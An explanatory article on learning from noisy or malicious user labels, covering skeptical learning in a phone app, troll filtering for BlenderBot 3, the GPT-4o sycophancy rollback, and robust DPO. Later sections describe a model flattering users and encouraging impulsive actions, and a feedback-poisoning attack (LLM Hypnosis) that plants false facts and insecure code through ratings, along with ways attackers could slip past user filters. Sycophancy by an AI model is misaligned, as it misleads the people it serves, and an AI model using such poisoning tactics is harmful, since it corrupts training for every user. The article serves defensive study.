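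According to *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020), this overconfidence causes two problems. The program may not ask about the gym, so it never learns that the gym exists. It may also keep disputing correct answers, however reliable the student has been.

Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with Gaussian processes, which estimate both a score and the uncertainty of that score. For each label, the model calculates an average score μ from the training examples, giving more influence to similar ones. It also calculates a standard deviation σ, which grows as the new example becomes less like the training data. The program then makes two random choices:

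P(ask) = 1 − Φ(μ_model / σ)

P(dispute) = Φ((μ_model − μ_user) / σ)

μ_model is the score of the predicted label and μ_user that of the user's label. Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The second formula applies only when the two labels differ. The table gives invented values for a familiar place and a new one.

| | μ_model | μ_user | σ | Chance of asking | Chance of disputing a different answer |
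|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar place | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1% | 98% |
| New place | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 46% | 54% |

The program now asks often in the new place and rarely in the familiar one, which solves the first problem, but it only partly solves the second. The predicted label always has the highest score, so μ_model − μ_user is never negative. The chance that the app disputes an answer that differs from its prediction is therefore at least one half, even where the model has learned almost nothing.

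In a test on artificial data with six classes, simulated users gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. The random forest beat the Gaussian processes, by about 5%, only when errors were rare and examples from all the classes arrived in random order. In the other cases it either had to ask about almost every example to match them or stopped asking too soon. It did worst when the classes arrived one after another, because it became confident after seeing mostly one class. The Gaussian processes always did better when they could dispute users' labels, though this took 10 to 20 extra questions.

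Bontempelli and colleagues also applied both methods to the data from the 72 students. The random forest stopped improving after about 70 rounds, while the Gaussian processes improved until about round 200. The Gaussian processes questioned only about 15 answers, and their score fell between those of a version that questioned every answer and one that questioned none.

The simulated users in the artificial test were more realistic than those of Zhang and colleagues, because they could answer wrongly again after the app disputed a wrong answer. But the second error was independent of the first, so the test left out people who repeat the same mistake. The simulated users also never abandoned a correct answer when the app disputed it. Real people might, like the participants in Ghai and colleagues' study who went along with wrong predictions.

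### Showing a past answer that conflicts with the new one

All these versions check only new answers. A wrong answer that gets into the training data stays there, and it makes the model less likely to flag similar mistakes later. The risk is greatest at the start, when the model has too little training data to flag any answers.

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called CINCER. When a new label looks suspicious, the program also shows the user a counter-example, which is a past example that conflicts with the new label. Suppose a student answers "home" and the model predicts "university". The app might show that the student answered "university" last Tuesday, when the phone's readings were similar. The student can then correct today's answer, Tuesday's answer or both.

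CINCER looks for the past example that contributes most to the model's doubt. If θ stands for the model's current weights and θ₋ₖ for the weights it would have after training without past example *k*, the program should choose the *k* that maximises

P(ỹ | *x*; θ₋ₖ) − P(ỹ | *x*; θ)

Suppose the model gives today's answer, "home", a probability of 0.15. Without Monday's example the probability would be 0.20, and without Tuesday's it would be 0.45. The differences are 0.05 and 0.30, so the program shows Tuesday's example.

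Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every past example. CINCER instead estimates the effect with influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a model would change if one example were removed. It chooses the past example with the highest value of

−∇ℓ(*x*, ỹ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ)

∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on an example. The score is high when the gradients for the two examples point in opposite directions, so that fitting the past example makes the new answer fit worse. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights. The standard formula uses a different matrix, but Teso and colleagues found that it gave unreliable results for neural networks trained on noisy labels. To save computation, they calculated F only for the network's last layer.

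They prove that, for models trained with cross-entropy, the example that best explains the doubt is the one that most influences how well the model fits the new answer. The program considers only past examples whose label matches its prediction, so in the phone example it would choose among earlier "university" answers. If the earlier answer it shows is correct, today's is probably wrong, and if today's is correct, the earlier one may be wrong.

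Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets, including handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and medical records of breast tumours. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random, including those in the small starting set. They compared CINCER with skeptical learning without counter-examples and with a version that deleted the counter-example when the user stood by the new label. CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more labels than these methods. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the others, and only about 5% of its questions involved two correct labels. It corrected roughly two new labels for every old one.

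Showing the user the most similar past example was less effective. On census data, this simpler rule led to as many corrections as CINCER but a less accurate model, so it matters which labels the user corrects.

This method suits random errors, because a wrong label usually has many correct ones nearby that contradict it. Systematic errors are harder to fix. If a student has labelled the library "home" a dozen times, the wrong labels support one another, and correcting one leaves eleven. Teso and colleagues suggest that showing several counter-examples together could help. The user must also recognise the past example. People can easily compare two pictures of a digit, but a student may not remember where they were last Tuesday.

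### Four weeks with real users

The earlier tests used simulated replies to disputed answers. In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) collected replies from real people. Of 77 students at the University of Trento who installed the i-Log app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers. All 42 who completed a background questionnaire came from the department of information engineering and computer science, and 90% of them were men. Everyone who answered at least 75% of the questions received €30, and three of the most active participants, chosen at random, won €100.

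Data collection took four weeks. In the first week, the app asked for the student's location every 30 minutes, and the program accepted every answer. The half-hourly questions continued in the second and third weeks, and at 7 pm each day the app also disputed answers that the model had flagged as suspicious. It showed a time and the predicted location and asked whether the prediction was correct. A student who said no then gave the location again. In the fourth week, the app stopped asking for locations and sent a daily list of its predictions so that students could mark the wrong ones.

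The program used the Gaussian processes from 2020, with two changes. The sensor data did not reach the model in time for it to choose when to ask, so the app asked about every half hour. To avoid interrupting students, the app also waited until the evening to dispute any answers, so they had to remember where they had been hours earlier. The app did not show counter-examples, so a student had no way to correct a mistake from the first week.

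On most days, students left more than half of the disputes unanswered. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to phones without an internet connection and to students who did not reply in time. When students did answer, they accepted the model's label in 25% of disputes and repeated their original answer in 60% (80% of the remaining cases). In the other 15%, they must have chosen a third location.

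Students therefore changed their label in about 40% of the disputes they answered, although Bontempelli and colleagues count only the 25% as revisions. If students left exactly half of the disputes unanswered, they changed their label in about one in five of all disputes.

These changes did not measurably improve the model. Averaged over all users, its F1 score was almost the same as that of a model trained on the answers exactly as users gave them.

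Bontempelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. The participants may have been reliable from the start, because the study was short and asked only about location. Missing sensor readings made the predictions worse, and there were many of them because some phones did not support a sensor or the owner had switched it off. Few people answered the disputes, and those who did may have found them annoying and rejected the model's label without thinking. The number of students sending sensor data also fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last.

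The rule for disputing answers may also have contributed. If the study used the 2020 formula unchanged, the app disputed at least half of the answers that differed from its predictions, however little training the model had. In the original method, this rule applied only to answers the program had selectively requested. In the Trento study it applied to every half hour of the day, so the app may have questioned many correct answers.

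The results were more favourable in the fourth week, when students rated an average of 76% of the predictions as correct. Bontempelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could answer many questions for the students. But each list had about 30 predictions, and students marked only the wrong ones, so any mistake they overlooked counted as correct. They also left more than half of the lists unanswered. Most of the locations they had reported earlier were homes, so a program that always predicted "home" might have done fairly well too.

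Even if the 76% figure is accurate, it is evidence for letting the model answer some questions, not for disputing users' answers. The model without disputes performed equally well, so it could have saved people the same effort.

### Whose answer counts as the truth

The comparison between the two models treated the user's own label as the correct answer, so it could not detect a mistake that a user made consistently. Suppose a student studies every afternoon in another faculty's building but always answers "my faculty". The comparison would mark a model right for predicting "my faculty" and wrong for predicting "other faculty", even though the second prediction is true. If the model objected to the student's answer and the student rejected the objection, the study would record the objection as a mistake.

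Repeating an answer does not show that it is right. The 60% of disputes in which students kept their first answer could include correct answers, persistent mistakes and replies from people too annoyed to check. Not every accepted correction is an improvement either, because a student who cannot remember the morning may say yes just to finish quickly.

The score could also depend on whether the student's first or revised answer is treated as correct. Using the first answer would penalise a model for learning from a genuine correction, while using the revised answer would count any wrong suggestion the student accepted as correct.

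The researchers could have checked some of this against GPS coordinates. They note in their study design that these can show when a student is at the university or at their main home, but they report no comparison with the students' answers. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with students at the same university and found error rates above 10% for nearly four in five of them. The 2025 participants may have been more careful, but their consistency is not enough to show that.

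Bontempelli and colleagues rely on the user because they want the data to reflect each person's own view of their situation. Some labels do depend on that view. For example, only the student can decide whether their parents' house is their "main home" or "other people's home". Questioning the answer can reveal a slip, but no GPS reading can overrule the student's final answer. Other labels are matters of fact, such as whether someone was in a particular university building, and for these the researchers cannot tell a reliable student from a consistently mistaken one.

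### Four kinds of user

An average over all users can also hide differences between them. Bontempelli and colleagues explain their result partly by four types of user that Zeni and colleagues had identified. *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (Zhang, 2022), a doctoral thesis on the method, illustrates each type with one student, so the examples do not show how common each type is. The last column of the table gives a probable reason for each reported effect.

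| User | Reported effect of skeptical learning | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | Large benefit | Mistakes are scattered, so the correct answers still teach the model the pattern |
| Predictable | Large benefit | A regular routine is easy to learn, so unusual answers stand out |
| Reliable | No benefit and no harm | There are few mistakes to correct |
| Tricky | The model fails to learn | The answers contain no consistent pattern, or the pattern itself is wrong |

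Bus journeys show the difference between an inattentive student and a tricky one. The inattentive student correctly answers "travelling" on nine journeys out of ten and mistakenly answers "home" on the other. After enough journeys, the model gives "travelling" a probability of about 0.9 and "home" about 0.1. The next time the student answers "home" on the bus, suspicion is 0.8 and the app disputes the answer. The student probably notices the mistake and corrects it.

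If a tricky student answers "university" on every bus journey, the model learns to predict "university" from the readings of a moving bus. The answer and the prediction agree, so suspicion is zero and the app never objects. If the student instead picks locations at random, the model finds no reliable link between the readings and the answers, so its objections are little better than guesses.

The original tests suggest that the failure begins before the second answer. Zeni and colleagues simulated the replies to disputes and made them always correct, so a tricky user's second answer could not have misled the model. More likely, the model had learned too much from wrong first answers to identify which answers to dispute. A real tricky user could make the failure worse by repeating the wrong answer, which the program would accept.

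For the same reason, the method offers little protection against deliberate lies. Zhang and colleagues assume that users cooperate. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that CINCER could give a malicious user detailed control over the training data, because it lets users change old labels as well as new ones. They do not consider this a problem for a personal assistant, because people who mislead their own assistant get worse service from it.

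That argument is weaker when the data is for someone else. The Trento participants were supplying data for a research project, and their €30 depended on how many questions they answered, not on whether the answers were true. To catch a consistently wrong user, a program needs evidence other than that user's answers. Zhang and colleagues had such evidence, maps of university buildings, but used it only to count the errors and simulate the replies. The model could not use the maps to decide which answers to dispute.

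## Chatbots that learn from the public

The phone app could compare a student's answer only with that student's past. A public chatbot has thousands of users, so its developer can also compare them with one another. But anyone can join in, including people who want to cause trouble.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

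Published accounts do not establish how much the chatbot Tay learned from the trolls who are often said to have taught it to be racist. Microsoft had claimed on Tay's website that chatting made the bot smarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but, as PCWorld pointed out, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay added offensive phrases to its vocabulary after users told it to repeat them, but a bot can repeat a phrase on command without learning it. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

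### Helpers and trolls

Meta launched the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 for adults in the United States. Users could give each of its messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on the system, the company collected this feedback for later training instead of updating the bot during conversations. This gave researchers time to filter out bad data before training.

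*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of doing this. It uses "helpers" for people who give correct feedback and "trolls" for those who give careless or malicious feedback. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, tests how well a classifier learns to recognise offensive messages when some labels come from trolls.

The benchmark uses 30,000 messages that paid workers wrote and labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half are ordinary, and the workers wrote the other half to be difficult for a classifier, for example by being offensive without swearing. Ju and colleagues assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and changed the trolls' labels according to the type of troll. Each training set had only 200 messages, half from helpers and half from one type of troll. The error rate is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages,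 so random guessing scores 50%.

### Judging the message or the user

A message filter checks each label separately. A classifier trained on other messages predicts the label, and the program discards the message if the user's label differs. A user filter instead counts how often a person's labels differ from the predictions, assuming that someone who gives one malicious label will probably give more. *BlenderBot 3* offers some support for this assumption, because users who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write another.

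The most successful method in most of the tests uses both filters:

1. The program divides the training messages into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to predict the withheld labels.
2. It works out what share of each user's labels differ from the predictions. If the share is above a threshold, it discards everything from that user.
3. It checks the remaining users' messages one by one and discards those whose labels differ from the predictions.
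4. It trains a classifier on what is left and uses it to clean a small validation set, which helps decide when to stop training. It then trains the final classifier on the cleaned data.

The table shows the final error rates. In the last column, the program knew exactly which labels were wrong and removed only those.

| Type of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Message filter | Both filters | Perfect filter |
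|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Difficult messages, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Labels everything "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Labels everything "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Difficult unsafe messages only, all labelled "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
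| None (helpers only) | Correct labels | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Adding the user filter made no difference against lazy trolls, whose errors are random. It helped most against trolls who give every message the same label, because the message filter alone had almost no effect on them.

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but this is true only when a user filter is combined with a message filter. The user filter alone never beat the message filter alone, and its error rate against standard trolls was 23%. When it removes trolls who are sometimes honest, it also discards their correct labels, and it doesn't remove other users' mistakes.

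Even the combined method discards a lot of good data. Against safe trolls, it found 96% of the wrong labels, but 60% of the messages it removed were correctly labelled. Losing this data matters less for a company with millions of ratings than for an experiment with 200 messages.

All the filters failed against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier never receives this kind of difficult, offensive message with a correct label, so it has little basis for detecting a wrong one. That does not fully explain the failure, because the error rate rose from 21% to 38% even though the user filter alone removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers'.

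A gentler method, Soft PURR (per-user robust removal), gives each message a score that also depends on the rest of the user's record:

score = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages, and α sets their relative weights. Suppose α is 0.5, the program discards scores below 0.5, and *f* is 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.8, the score is 0.6 and the message stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the program discards the message. Soft PURR did no harm when all the users were helpers, but it was less effective than the combined method against every type of troll.

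### What ten labels can show

An invented example shows why a user's record helps. Suppose one user in ten is a standard troll, who reverses 80% of labels, and the classifier's predictions are right 80% of the time. A helper's label differs from the prediction only when the classifier is wrong, or 20% of the time. A troll's label differs when either the label or the prediction is wrong but not both, which happens 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

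A single disagreement is weak evidence. The chance that it comes from a troll is

0.1 × 0.68 / (0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 27%

The user is therefore still more likely to be a helper whose message the classifier misjudged. With ten labels, the evidence becomes much stronger.

| Labels out of ten that differ from the prediction | Chance that the user is a troll |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 6 | 81% |
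| 7 | 97% |

If the program discards users who disagree with more than half of the predictions, it catches 81% of these trolls and wrongly discards 0.6% of helpers.

The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes on one person's messages are independent. A helper who writes in a dialect that the classifier often misclassifies would repeatedly disagree with it, and so would one who looks for messages that it gets wrong. The filter could discard both helpers' labels, although these would be the most useful for correcting the classifier.

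### Patient trolls and extra accounts

A troll can evade the user filter by labelling honestly at first. If someone labels ten messages honestly and then behaves like a standard troll for the next ten, on average 2 of the first ten labels and 6.8 of the second ten differ from the predictions, or 44% overall. The chance that the user filter discards the troll falls from 81% to 19%, and more honest labels at the start would lower it further. The message filter still removes about six of the eight false labels, but the other two enter the training data.

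The developer could judge each user by their latest ten labels alone, but helpers would then have many more chances to fail. A helper who gives 200 honest labels, judged in 20 separate groups of ten, has about a 12% chance of failing at least once.

If a troll opens ten accounts and gives one label from each, no account has a record to judge. An account with one label disagrees with either all of the predictions or none, so the user filter discards only the messages that the message filter already discards. The developer would need other evidence to link the accounts, such as a shared network address. With enough accounts, a troll can also teach the classifier to expect false labels on a certain kind of message, much as the tricky student taught the phone app, so that honest users become the ones who disagree with its predictions.

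Ju and colleagues did not test either tactic or study repeated rounds of training, in which errors that get through one filter could weaken the next. Short records are also a problem with honest users. In the BlenderBot 3 data, people reacted to at least one message in only 19% of conversations, and those conversations averaged two or three reactions each. Some people had several conversations, but many must have left far fewer than ten ratings.

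### How many BlenderBot users were unhelpful

Estimates of the share of unhelpful users depend on what counts as unhelpful. Meta asked three paid workers to judge each message in a sample from BlenderBot 3's users. *BlenderBot 3* reports that, by majority vote, the workers called 31% of the messages bad and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all the messages.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a division they describe as "relatively arbitrary". In a conversation of average length (23 messages), two flagged messages were enough. 26% of the conversations met this definition, although the introduction gives the share of adversarial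 participants as about 30%.

Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Xu and colleagues paid workers to judge bot messages, including many that users had already rated.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Share that the paid workers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
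| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because the workers also approved of most messages that nobody had rated. A thumbs-down was stronger evidence of a problem, but the workers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users had called nonsensical or inappropriate. Those users were not necessarily lying, since people often disagree about what makes a good reply.

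In adversarial conversations, the workers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had given a thumbs-up, compared with 91.7% in other conversations. The bot's unrated messages were also worse in adversarial conversations, so part of the gap is unrelated to the users' honesty. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these users was probably genuine.

Filtering users by their record helped only slightly. Xu and colleagues used users' ratings to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will consider a reply good. Its accuracy was 80.7% with all the ratings and 82.0% after a filter removed suspicious accounts. Training on paid workers' labels instead gave 88.8%, although there were only a quarter as many labels as ratings, and combining the labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The test labels also came from paid workers, which favours a model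 trained on their judgements. Even so, the small gain from filtering suggests that dishonest accounts were not the main problem with the ratings.

In Ju and colleagues' test on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's users, Soft PURR identified bad messages more accurately than a message filter did. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the test shows that a user's record helps to detect bad messages but doesn't show whether it helps to detect dishonest ratings.

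### Sincere ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

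OpenAI used a type of training in which the model writes answers to prompts and a program scores each answer with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, so OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of each change's contribution.

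An example with invented numbers shows how honest ratings could have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though every rating correctly records what someone liked.

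A filter for trolls would not catch this problem and could make it worse. If most people prefer the flattering answer, a classifier trained on their ratings predicts a thumbs-up for it. The few users who object to flattery would then resemble trolls in the data. Collecting more ratings would only make the majority's preference clearer.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, but they depended partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive results from users over the testers' impressions.

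OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good. It said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but some may remain satisfied with an answer that misled them.

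### Changing a model for everyone with a few ratings

A malicious user could also try to teach a chatbot something false through its rating buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like any other user, can write prompts and rate the replies but cannot edit the replies or the training data. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement and rates it positively. If the developer later trains the model on users' ratings, the model may repeat the statement to other users.

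Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a training method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. In the basic test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. In one experiment, the false statement described an animal that does not exist. The model chose the false description over the true answer in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the attack.

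In a similar test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred had a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73% when ordinary examples outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1. A large company may collect far more ratings than the roughly 10,000 ordinary examples in that test, so a hundred might not be enough to alter a commercial chatbot.

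The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the news when it was trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them malicious. When Hillel and colleagues increased the training set to 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, 16% of its answers contained false content. An attacker would need thousands of ratings even for this modest effect.

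Insecure code was an exception. After the basic attack, the model switched off an important security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact, so attackers could more realistically teach it bad habits than false beliefs about invented animals.

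The training method also matters. When Hillel and colleagues switched to one that learns from pairs of answers, they reported effects of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these results comparable to the original attack, but 11% is far below the 65% in the main experiment.

They acknowledge that they tested few topics and only open models, and that commercial systems may have safeguards outsiders cannot examine. They also checked whether a user could get GPT-5, a much larger model, to produce the false statement, but did not test whether ratings could change the model. They call for developers to audit and clean user feedback before training on it, and say they have contacted major providers, but their main experiments do not test any defence.

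A filter based on users' records might stop the simplest version of the attack. At two or three ratings per conversation, as in the BlenderBot 3 data, one user would need about 40 conversations to give a hundred ratings, and a long run of positive ratings for the same strange claim should stand out. The developer could also limit how many ratings count from each account. But an attacker with a hundred accounts could give one rating from each and avoid both defences. And if nobody else has asked about the invented animal, there are no honest ratings to contradict the false ones.

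## Flipped preference labels in language model training

Developers ask labellers to compare two answers to the same prompt, and the resulting preference label marks one answer as better. A flipped label marks the worse answer as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the labels to adjust the language model directly, without a reward model.

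Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the qualities of the two answers. The function σ gives 50% when the answers are equally good and 80% when A's quality is higher by 1.39. A reward model learns scores that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

### What one flipped pair does in DPO

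DPO replaces the quality scores with the language model's own probabilities. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. If the label says that *y*₁ is better than *y*₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(*z*), where *z* = β [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ]

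β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Then *z* is log 4, and σ(*z*) is 0.8, so the model in effect gives the label a probability of 80%.

Let *v* be the direction of weight change that makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and let σ(*z*) be the probability the model gives the correct label. A correct label moves the weights by β(1 − σ(*z*))*v*, and a flipped label on the same pair moves them by −βσ(*z*)*v*. At the start of training, σ(*z*) is 0.5, so the two updates are equally large. Once σ(*z*) reaches 0.8, a correct label moves the weights by 0.2β*v* and a flipped one by −0.8β*v*, so one flipped label cancels four correct labels on similar pairs.

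The two updates always differ by β*v*. In a log-linear model, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features, *v* stays the same throughout training. Anyone who has the features can therefore calculate the effect of any flip in advance, which helps both attackers and defenders. In a full language model, *v* changes as the weights change.

### Disagreement, carelessness and intent

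Honest people often disagree about which answer is better, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a dataset in which 30% of the labels favour B describes them correctly. BlenderBot 3's users, for example, disagreed considerably with the paid workers who judged the same replies.

Honest disagreement and carelessness can produce the same rate of agreement between labellers. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two honest labellers chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If one answer is obviously better, two careless labellers who each click the wrong button 30% of the time also agree 58% of the time. A developer can estimate carelessness from such obvious pairs, but labellers may be more or less careful on difficult ones.

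Some careless labelling produces errors that are close to random. If the answers appear in random order, a worker who always picks the first one flips the labels on about half of the clear-cut pairs. A worker who always picks the longer answer makes systematic errors, flipping the label whenever the shorter answer is clearly better. When people disagree about a pair, an attacker's flipped label can pass for an unusual opinion because neither label is plainly false.

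### Correcting for random flips

If a developer knows how often labellers slip, a change to the loss can cancel the effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips each label independently with probability *e*, which must be below one half. They replace the DPO loss with

(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*) × L(given label) − *e*/(1 − 2*e*) × L(reversed label)

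With *e* = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and 0.33.

To see why this works, let L be the loss on the label a careful person would have given and L′ the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − *e*, the dataset contains the careful label, and the formula gives [(1 − *e*)L − *e*L′] / (1 − 2*e*). With probability *e*, it contains the reverse, and L and L′ swap places. In the average of the two cases, the L′ terms cancel and leave

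[(1 − *e*)² − *e*²] L / (1 − 2*e*) = L

because (1 − *e*)² − *e*² equals 1 − 2*e*. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average equals the loss on careful labels.

The table shows the effect on the updates for pairs where everyone would prefer the same answer and the model already gives that answer an 80% probability. Conservative DPO, an earlier remedy similar to the label smoothing used on the bird data, treats each label as only 80% certain. The updates are in units of β*v*, and positive ones move the model towards the better answer.

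| Method | Update from a correct label | Update from a flipped label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| Corrected DPO | 0.53 | −1.13 | 0.20 |

Suppose 20% of the preference labels are flipped, and the model already gives the better response an 80% probability of being preferred. On average, ordinary DPO stops there, and conservative DPO pulls the model back towards 68%. Corrected DPO keeps raising the probability with an average gradient weight of 0.20, the same as ordinary DPO would have with no flips.

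The correction also makes each update larger, so the result depends more on chance. The variance of the corrected loss on a pair is *e*(1 − *e*)*z*² / (1 − 2*e*)², which is 0.44*z*² when *e* is 0.2, 6*z*² when it is 0.4 and about 25*z*² when it is 0.45. At 0.5, the labels are random and the formula divides by zero. For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the method needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data, or 2.8 times as many at *e* = 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

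A large network may also undermine the averaging. Compared with ordinary DPO, the correction adds *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or 0.33 in the table, to the strength of the update from every label. This addition stays the same even when the model is already certain of the label. If correct labels on similar pairs push the other way, the effects balance, but a network that memorises individual pairs could become more and more confident in wrong labels.

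Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate *e* as known in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. If the value is wrong, the model learns the wrong level of honest disagreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and carelessness flips 20% of the labels, so that 62% of the labels favour A. Correcting with *e* = 0.2 recovers the 70%. A developer who mistakes some of the disagreement for carelessness and uses *e* = 0.3 trains the model to predict an 80% majority.

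The experiments used language models, though not the largest ones. In the first, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, an early and fairly small model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled 10,000 pairs of reviews, and a program flipped 40% of the labels. The model's reviews scored 0.88 out of 1 for positive sentiment with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels. In RLHF, correcting the reward model's loss raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

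This test suited the method because the flips were random, the rate was known, and the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores. They also trained Llama-2-7b, a model with seven billion weights, on human preferences about dialogue, assuming a flip rate of 10%. They measured how often its answers beat the ones labellers had chosen. Ordinary DPO improved this win rate by 46% over the starting model, and the corrected version by 51%.

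### When an attacker chooses the pairs

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs and an attacker flips the labels on all 20 that concern one subject. The flip rate is 20% overall but 100% on that subject. At the start of training, each flipped label pushes the model the wrong way by 0.5 under ordinary DPO and by 0.83 under the correction, with no correct labels on the subject to offset it.

The correction multiplies the effect of changing one label by 1/(1 − 2*e*), which is 1.67 at *e* = 0.2 and 2.5 at *e* = 0.3. When flips are random, the correct labels on similar pairs are amplified enough to compensate, but when an attacker chooses the flips, the correction can strengthen the attack.

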